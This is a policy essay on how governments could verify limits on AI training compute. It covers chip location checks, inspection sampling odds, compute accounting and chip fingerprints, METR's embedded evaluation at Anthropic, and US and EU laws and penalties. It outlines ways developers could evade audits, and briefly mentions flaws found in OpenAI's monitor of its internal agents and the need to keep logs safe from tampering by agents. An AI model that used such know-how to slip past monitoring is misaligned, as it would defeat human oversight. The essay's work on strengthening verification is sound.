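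A third way to locate a chip is to time its replies to signals from servers in known places. A fast enough reply shows that the chip cannot be far from the server. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on advanced chips for export. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a present-day chip and use it to fake the chip's location.

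All these checks start from a list of chips, and the hardest problem is finding chips that aren't on it. Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspected nuclear sites that governments had declared. Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing limits on AI and call detecting hidden capacity the determining problem. Baker and colleagues also treat detecting hidden capacity as a separate task from checking known data centres.

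Counting chips at least shows officials how large the problem could be. If they could account for all but 5,000 H100s, and someone had connected those in a secret data centre, the cluster could pass the European threshold in about two months and the Californian one in about nineteen.

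## Records, sampling and resident inspectors

The compute thresholds now in law apply to running totals, so an inspector checking a total has to find out what a developer's chips did on every day he was absent. He can visit more often, be based on site, or rely on records made while he was away.

### What random visits can catch

Suppose that an inspector could see a breach on a share q of days, and that he makes n visits on days he picks at random. The chance that at least one visit catches the breach is

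1 − (1 − q)^n

If a mill visibly breaks the law on one day in ten, an inspector has a 34 per cent chance of catching it in four visits and needs 22 visits for a 90 per cent chance. In 1845 an officer took about eight months to visit all his mills once, so 22 visits to the same mill would have taken nearly fifteen years.

The size of the inspectorate determines n, the number of visits, and the wording of the law strongly affects q, the chance that a visit proves an offence. Under the relay system q was close to zero even at a mill that overworked its women every day, because an officer had to see the same woman at work in 21 half-hours to prove it. If q is one in a thousand, 400 visits have only a one-in-three chance of proving the offence at least once. The Act of 1850 did more to expose a mill that ran late every night than any increase in staff that Parliament would have paid for could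 have done, because it raised q almost to one for visits after six.

The formula assumes that the owner has no warning. If a lookout gives the overlooker time to stop the engine on half the visits, q falls by half.

Unlike a mill's habits, a forbidden training run occupies one unbroken stretch of the year, so q is the fraction of the year that the run lasts. The shortest run time in the table is how long the hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips takes to reach the European threshold.

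| Length of the run | Chance that four random visits a year include one during the run | Visits a year needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 68% | 11 |
| 45 days | 41% | 23 |
| 14½ days | 15% | 74 |

A developer that can get twice as many chips can finish a training run in half the time. Visits are therefore least effective against the developers with the most computing power.

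Visits also have to be unpredictable. If an inspector came every 91 days, a developer could fit a 90-day run between two visits. Choosing a random day in each quarter would not help much, because a developer visited on the tenth day would know that nobody was coming back that quarter. The developer could start a run the next morning and face only about a one-in-ten chance of a visit before it ended. An inspectorate can prevent this by making a visit equally likely on every day of the year, regardless of when earlier visits took place. With an average of four visits a year, the chance of catching a 90-day run is then 63 per cent instead of 68, but the developer can't use past visits to predict the next one.

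All these figures assume that an inspector who visits during a forbidden run will recognise it. He might if the rule limited the number of chips in a cluster, but if it set a compute threshold, he would see only that the racks were busy. If he recognised the run only one time in ten, four visits a year would catch a 90-day run about 10 per cent of the time.

### Reading the log afterwards

An inspector does not have to be present during a run if there is a record of it that nobody can alter. He can come a month later and read what happened, whether the run lasted fourteen days or ninety.

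An auditor can detect false entries in a log without reading all of it. If 5 per cent of the entries are false, an auditor who checks 59 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. A sample of 59 works almost as well for a log of ten million entries as for one of ten thousand.

Sampling log entries might solve, with little work, the problem that Horner could not, provided several conditions hold. The auditor must be able to recognise a false entry, and must choose which entries to examine after the developer can no longer change them. The log must also be complete, because a sample cannot include a job that nobody recorded. A mill's register met none of these conditions, because the owner or his clerk wrote it and could leave out whatever he liked.

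The auditor also has to measure the 5 per cent as a share of computing rather than of log entries. Suppose a log has 10,000 entries, and a single false one conceals 5 per cent of the developer's computing. A random sample of 59 entries would include it only 0.6 per cent of the time. The auditor can correct this by sampling chip-hours instead of entries, so that a job that used a thousand times as much computing is a thousand times as likely to be drawn. Each draw then has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the false entry, and 59 draws find it 95 per cent of the time.

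The auditor needs 299 draws to find, with the same confidence, a falsehood that covers only 1 per cent of computing. Whether that last 1 per cent matters depends on how much computing the developer has.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, an auditor multiplies the number of chips a developer has by the hours in the period. The auditor then subtracts the chip-hours used by every job for which the developer can show a lawful purpose, and checks whether the remainder is large enough to hide a forbidden training run.

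At the useful speed of an H100 chip, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes about 69 million. The table shows the share of a developer's yearly computing that each run would use.

| Chips | Chip-hours in a year | Share that could hide 10^25 operations | Share that could hide 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 million | 7.9% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 0.8% | 7.9% |
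| 1,000,000 | 8.8 billion | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Rough records are enough to rule out a training run of 10^26 operations by a developer with 10,000 chips, but a developer with a million chips would have to account for more than 99 per cent of its computing to rule out the same run. Records therefore have to become more exact as developers grow and as better training methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

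Idle chips complicate an audit. Some chips are always waiting for repairs, and others are spares or new chips that haven't been switched on yet. If a developer with 100,000 chips reported that 7 per cent of its capacity had been idle over a year, that would be 61 million chip-hours, nearly enough for a run of 10^26 operations. An auditor would want evidence that the chips had been idle. The electricity bill could provide some, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

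The developer could also hide a forbidden run among the explained hours by describing it as customer service or safety testing, so an auditor would have to sample those hours as well. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, argues that technical ambiguities in such counts create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for closing them. One aim is to avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, which could happen if every safety test counted towards a developer's limit.

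### Audited disclosures

In November 2026 three members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed making this kind of accounting a regular public report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) calls for AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and for outside auditors to check the figures. The auditors would verify first that the computing they can see is divided as the company claims, and then that the company is not doing other computing that they cannot see.

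Lifland considers accounting for chips necessary for almost any plan to slow AI development short of turning the chips off. For example, a rule might require a company to wait before letting its own researchers use a new model. The company could evade it by running the model on unmonitored chips, so enforcing even a rule that does not mention compute requires accounting for the chips.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

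1. The company logs every job, with the type of chip, the time, the chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started.
2. It converts different kinds of chip into a common unit, and uses people and AI to sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities. A random draw weighted by compute selects the projects.
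4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

If mislabelled projects make up 5 per cent of the compute in that class, thirty draws have a 79 per cent chance of including at least one. If the mislabelling continued into the next report, the chance of drawing one across both reports would be 95 per cent. But someone would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled, and its description would come from the company that had mislabelled it.

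The disclosures would support a cap on the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable. Lifland gives 10 per cent as an example. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not think a year would be enough, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting. In their illustration, a company that devotes 66 per cent of its compute to capabilities cuts this to 20 per cent and uses most of the difference to serve customers.

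Dean and Larsen say their basic procedure would not withstand a real slowdown, when companies would have much more to gain from cheating. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with additional measures. Nobody has tried this, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident of any detail.

Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the rule. Suppose it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute. A company that reported 15 per cent might actually be using 21 per cent, which breaks the cap but is still less than a third of the 66 per cent in the illustration, so most of the slowdown would remain. With a compute threshold, the same error would be far more serious, because 6 per cent of a million chips' computing in a year is enough for seven runs of 10^26 operations.

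The violations that are hardest for an auditor to catch may not require any false entries. Dean and Larsen worry most about a company that has the work done on somebody else's chips, and about research that the company labels as harmless although it improves capabilities. They also exempt customers' conversations from the logs if the company has promised not to keep those customers' data. That seems reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but an auditor could not read what these customers asked the model to do, and a customer friendly with the company might be doing its research.

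Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies could not evade by relabeling their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave useful research uncounted. They note that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does, would meet all their requirements. A cap on that total would be close to a limit on the number of chips, which an inspector could count. They prefer a more complicated rule because it lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety and on customers.

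Parts of this already exist. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how it divides its compute, as one of three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute the company used for research and development in the week from 13 to 20 July. Anthropic chose the definitions and the week and did the counting itself. It said outside evaluators would monitor such figures in future.

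### Monitoring built into chips

A developer's own software usually makes these logs, so a dishonest developer could change the software. One way round this is to have the chip keep the record itself.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the parameters of the model in their memory without revealing them. The developer would keep enough information about each training run for someone to repeat parts of it. An inspector could later take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints and ask the developer to show which declared run each came from. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret one.

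An inspector may need to examine only a small sample of a developer's chips to detect a secret run. Suppose a developer with a million chips used 20,000 of them for such a run. An inspector who examined 149 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that had taken part, even if the run had ended months before. This assumes that every chip in the run had saved a fingerprint, that the developer could not erase it and that the inspector could get hold of the chips he picked.

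The second assumption is doubtful. Avellar and Grunewald describe an export case in which inspectors allegedly saw replica servers, and MIRI warns that an attacker could extract a chip's secret key. Both examples concern much simpler checks. Chips already in use would also lack the feature unless manufacturers could add it through a software update, which an owner might try to undo.

Nobody yet enforces a compute limit in this way. The H100's location checks are the closest chip monitoring has come to practical use, but they do not show what a chip has computed. Data-centre operators routinely collect figures on their chips' activity and power use, which a regulator could use now, but it would have to rely on the operator to supply them.

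### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked every leading AI company to embed a team of outside evaluators on its premises, with continuing access close to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

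Anthropic committed itself to the plan at once. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Amodei's evaluators are private organisations that a company has let in. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of three major proposals in Congress, has a similar provision that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer.

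The royal commissioners of 1833 rejected resident officials because of the cost. Cost is less of an obstacle for AI companies. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

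The second group of evaluators comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

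These terms are better than a factory inspector's in some respects. Horner could enter any mill, but he had no desk there, and an overlooker who chatted with him like a colleague would soon have lost his job. In other respects the terms are much worse. Parliament gave Horner his powers, and no mill owner could withdraw them or cut a paragraph from his reports.

An embedded evaluator would also be in a better position than an inspector living in a mill would have been. One mill owner said he could cheat an inspector even if the inspector were "living in the mill", where following 335 workers would have taken 9,045 observations a day. An evaluator with access to the job logs can search millions of entries in seconds and ask the engineer who started a suspicious job what it was for. Being on site mainly helps the evaluator test the records, since watching a rack of chips would not show what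 it had computed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already examined a different question at Anthropic, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

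METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was an index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

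*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators, unlike outsiders, could see scores for models Anthropic had not released and the dates when most employees could first use each model. The evaluators neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR's evaluators could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately, which a visit to a data centre would not have allowed. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, its central estimate was only slightly under two, and it conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic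 risk from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public learned METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe estimates of progress in training methods, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other things.

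For an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. By contrast, the team with much deeper access had to leave out far more, probably because it had seen much more that a competitor could use.

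Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and METR did not have to change its main conclusions. But outsiders cannot repeat the work, and there is already a dispute they would need the evidence to settle. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves credit for less than half of the speed-up. His starting point is a model in which

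software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI as well as people. If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress rises by 46 per cent. If the company also doubles the compute it uses for experiments, progress doubles. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had good reason to increase labour and compute together, and that METR credited AI with some of the progress that came from the extra compute. METR had said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But experiments also use compute, and a threshold for single training runs does not cover them. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on research compute like the one Lifland proposes would slow development more than METR's attribution suggests.

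METR was estimating a speed and had no limit to check, so the assessment does not show whether embedded evaluators could enforce a limit on compute. Bot Mutiny reports that the evaluators had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have come closer to such a test. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### What employees can say

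A resident evaluator still depends partly on what people tell him. Horner needed the anonymous letter about Bracewell's mill at Earby to find thirteen children in a building he had just searched.

Even in a large mill, fear of dismissal could keep every worker from writing to the inspector. If each of 300 hands had one chance in a hundred of writing and decided independently, the chance of at least one letter would be 95 per cent. But they all depended on the same employer, and when he dismissed one worker for talking, the other 299 became less likely to write.

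Staff at AI companies are in most ways better placed than mill hands to report violations. They have scarce skills and can usually find another job. A forbidden training run would also need engineers who understood what they were running, whereas a woman at a loom might not know how many hours her neighbour had worked. But like mill hands, AI staff may be deterred by what happens to colleagues who talk to outsiders.

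On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was evaluating OpenAI from outside. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

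It is unclear from the public record which account is right. The two may overlap, because a researcher could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Either way, other employees could decide it is safest to say little to evaluators unless they know exactly what they are allowed to say. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team as colleagues helps, at least as long as the company means it.

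### Where AI developers differ from mills

In 1845 nineteen officers covered about 4,000 mills. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs. With a staff of a hundred, a government could station five people at each of twenty companies, so AI inspection need not face the shortage of officers that shaped factory inspection. This advantage would shrink if better training methods let many more organisations build dangerous models.

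Machines also make most of an AI developer's records. A mill's clerk could write "ten hours" beside a woman's name on Saturday for the whole week, and nothing else in the building would show that the entry was false. A training run leaves traces in the job scheduler, the storage system, the network equipment and the electricity meter. To hide the run, a developer would have to falsify all of these consistently, probably with the help of several people. But the developer owns the systems, and no outsider has much experience of auditing them for this purpose. AI agents now start jobs too, so the logs must be protected from tampering by the agents. Bot Mutiny mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI has since said that it patched those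 affecting its live systems.

Developers' secrets are a greater obstacle than any the factory inspectors met. Horner needed to know a mill's hours and its workers' ages, which were worth little to a competitor. He could name an owner in open court and print the details in a report to Parliament. An evaluator who checks a training run may learn how the company trains its models, which a rival would pay a great deal to know, so the evaluator can publish an opinion but often can't publish the reasons for it. Limits that an inspector can check by examining the equipment, such as slow connections between groups of chips, avoid much of this difficulty because the inspector never has to see the code.

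The consequences of missing a breach differ most. Stealing twenty minutes a day from a mill worker did harm that built up slowly, and the owner risked detection for as long as he continued. With a 34 per cent chance of detection each year, he had an 88 per cent chance of being found out within five years. A developer may need only one forbidden training run. If inspectors miss it, the developer has the model, can copy its files, and never needs to break the rule again.

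For the same reason, an accurate record may come too late. An auditor who reads a log in December can prove that a developer passed the threshold in October, and a court can impose a fine, but the developer will still know how it trained the model. Reports every two weeks would give auditors about six chances to notice a 90-day run before it finished, but a run of 14½ days could be over before they had checked the first report.

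## Who inspects AI developers, who settles the wording and what a breach costs

No law in force in the European Union or the United States caps the compute a developer may use. Existing laws impose duties on developers of large models, but differ in how far officials may inspect a company to check compliance. Three bills before Congress would give officials more power to inspect, and one of them would also let officials restrict how fast models improve.

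### Laws in force and bills in Congress

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these don't show whether the provider has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, examine the model itself, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. None of the three articles gives officials a right to enter a data centre and count the chips. By contrast, the factory inspectors could enter any working mill, but the evidence they found there was mostly the owner's own records.

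California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The think tank AEI compares them in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not create inspectors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. It adds that California still needs stronger means of evaluation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* treats as the law's main distinguishing feature.

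*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills in Congress. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies' own staff used them. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

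Only the SAFE draft comes close to limiting training. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include compute.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord that President Trump called "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. On 3 December the same companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, a month after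 the hiring deadline, so an auditor hired on time may start with no standards to audit against.

| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Who examines the developer | Limit on training or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission, or experts it appoints | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | No inspectors; developers publish and report | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed, in effect from January 2027 | A state office that receives developers' reports | None |
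| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Independent auditors | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Possible bounds on growth or inputs |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised in November | Independent verification organisations | None, but the government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor the developer hires | None |

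### Who picks the auditor

The mill surgeons were in much the same position as an auditor under the White House accord, because many depended on the goodwill of the people who wanted the certificate. Parliament addressed this in 1844 by letting the inspectors appoint and dismiss certifying surgeons, and by excluding any surgeon with a financial interest in a factory.

The FRONTIER Act would adopt part of that remedy. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July, and Trahan later revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, but the developer would choose the auditor and could pay it. The largest developers would also need an assessment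 from a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry.

The licence is a safeguard because it gives a verifying organisation good reason to report problems. If a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, the department would have to revoke its licence, which could put the organisation out of business. The department would not have to do so if the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

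But a licence does not stop developers from shopping around. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article in favour of the bill, argues that competition will reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. But a strict verifier probably takes longer and costs more, so developers might avoid it too. Under the 1844 Act a family could still choose its own doctor, but a magistrate with no stake in a factory then had to countersign the certificate. A regulator could keep competing verifiers and stop developers from picking lenient ones by assigning the verifiers itself and collecting their fees through a levy.

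Each verifier applying for a licence would also propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the department would decide whether they were adequate. Mill surgeons likewise used their own tests before Horner gave the surgeons under him a common scale of heights, and one doctor might pass a child whom another had turned away.

Supporters have a good reason for the arrangement. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers by arguing that the government could not simply pay its own staff to run tests that do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements of a federal framework with third-party audits rely on methods nobody has yet developed. This supports letting several organisations try different tests more strongly than it supports letting the developer pick among them.

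In September critics of the voluntary audits, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote jointly to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the standards. The coalition argued that voluntary commitments go "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

Government inspectors can come under pressure too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The report does not show that anyone altered a test result. The factory inspectors came under similar pressure in 1848, when the Home Secretary advised them not to prosecute owners merely for using relays. The English inspectors could refuse because an Act of Parliament had given them their powers, and evaluators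 whose authority rested on an informal arrangement would find it harder to do so.

Employees will often know more than the checker, no matter who picks the checker. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill would let any employee report an incident confidentially but dropped the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. An employee who informed the government could then lose their job, the same risk that kept most mill hands quiet.

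### What counts towards the total

In Lancashire, magistrates who often owned mills decided what section 26 meant. The judges in *Ryder v Mills* then settled its meaning in the owners' favour, though they suspected that Parliament had intended the opposite. Current definitions of training compute leave similar room for argument.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is clearer than most because it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning and any other "substantial modification". A developer could not leave out reinforcement learning on the grounds that it came later.

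Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and makes ten specialised versions, each taking another 5 × 10^24. Each version has used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the bill's threshold of 10^26, but the base model and all ten versions together have used 1.4 × 10^26. An official could argue that the bill counts "any" later fine-tuning of the base model, while the developer could reply that no single model includes more than one version's fine-tuning. Both readings fit the bill's wording, and a court that followed *Ryder v Mills* would probably not punish the developer for choosing the one that suited it.

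The bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's parameters. Either can happen without any training, so the phrase fits badly in a definition based on training compute. The official in charge would have 180 days to write criteria for it.

The bill's definition of a large developer also has gaps. A company qualifies only if it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory that spent $9 billion but sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo a yearly audit. California's Senate Bill 1047, which also set two thresholds, had the same weakness.

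The sums include the revenue and spending of a company's affiliates, but the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a subsidiary the developer owns directly. This is almost certainly a drafting slip, and a modern judge might depart from the literal wording, although Baron Parke's court declined to do so for section 26.

In Europe the disputed word is "cumulative". Erben and colleagues list techniques that need a rule for attributing compute, such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They also warn that companies now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. The Commission has issued guidelines on what compute to count, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A developer that disagrees with the guidelines could act on its own reading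 and wait for a court case, as the factory owners who used relays did.

The European threshold is easier to correct than California's definitions. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. In California, a state department will recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

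The July FRONTIER text would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but not lower it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, also notes this limit. The limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that the official cover the models that present catastrophic risk and take account of more efficient training. On the estimates that Seferis and Fist cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a ninth over the two years that the bill allows between reviews. The official could find that dangerous models had dropped below the threshold and have no power to lower it.

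The SAFE draft might avoid some of this. Hashim and colleagues quote it as letting the centre require companies to "specify" their bounds as well as keep to them. If that means the company writes its own bound and the government enforces it, the bound would work like the timetable that mill owners had to post from 1844. Its value would depend on what it measured, since an official could check a bound on the number of chips far more easily than one on the growth of capabilities, which developers do not yet measure in a consistent way. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At the rate Seferis and Fist cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth in that period. Parliament took less than a year to respond to *Ryder v Mills*, though it took three more to include the children.

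### What a developer would pay

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the European Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to the model is one of the grounds for a fine.

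The July version of the FRONTIER Act set higher penalties than the states did. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day in general, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, with criminal liability if the defiance is wilful. The SAFE draft's sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but do not state the size of the penalties there.

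Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $400 billion for 2025. The table shows how long it takes to bring in each sum.

| Penalty | Amount | Time for Alphabet to take it in |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 4 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (July), defying an emergency order for 90 days | $900 million | 20 hours |
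| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | $12 billion | 11 days |

A violation would only have to raise Alphabet's revenue by one part in 400,000 to bring in as much as California's maximum fine, although most of that revenue comes from advertising and is not the same as the gain from a breach. At the odds of about one in five that mill owners faced in Horner's campaign of 1836, the expected fine would be $200,000. Under the European maximum, the expected fine at the same odds would be $2.4 billion, which is probably more than Alphabet could save by skipping a safety evaluation.

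A fine based on turnover works less well against a company that has spent heavily and earned little. If a start-up with a turnover of €100 million spent €1 billion training a model, 3 per cent of turnover would be only €3 million, so the €15 million figure would apply, which is 1.5 per cent of what the company spent on the model. Under a cap on compute, such a company might have the most to gain from a secret training run.

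A breach can cost a developer more than a fine. The European Act and all three bills in Congress include some version of a power to keep a model off the market, which threatens all the income the developer expected from it. Developers may also face lawsuits. The SAFE draft would make them liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that complying with AI legislation should not by itself free a company from liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a court can award damages only after someone has been harmed, and a forbidden training run might harm nobody until much later.

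### The case against inspection powers

Opponents of inspection worry first about cost and delay. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports some industry pushback against the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, and quotes a critic of its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Smaller firms have the strongest complaint, because an audit costs them a larger share of their budget. The bill's sponsors responded by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* said this would let small innovators build instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape". For a company that has spent $1 billion in three years, a $10 million audit would add 1 per cent to that spending.

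Delay may matter more to large developers than the fee, because a developer racing a few rivals could lose its lead in three months. When the White House planned voluntary government testing of new models this year, industry leaders reportedly pressed for a review period of 14 days. According to The Record, the final order allowed up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier version.

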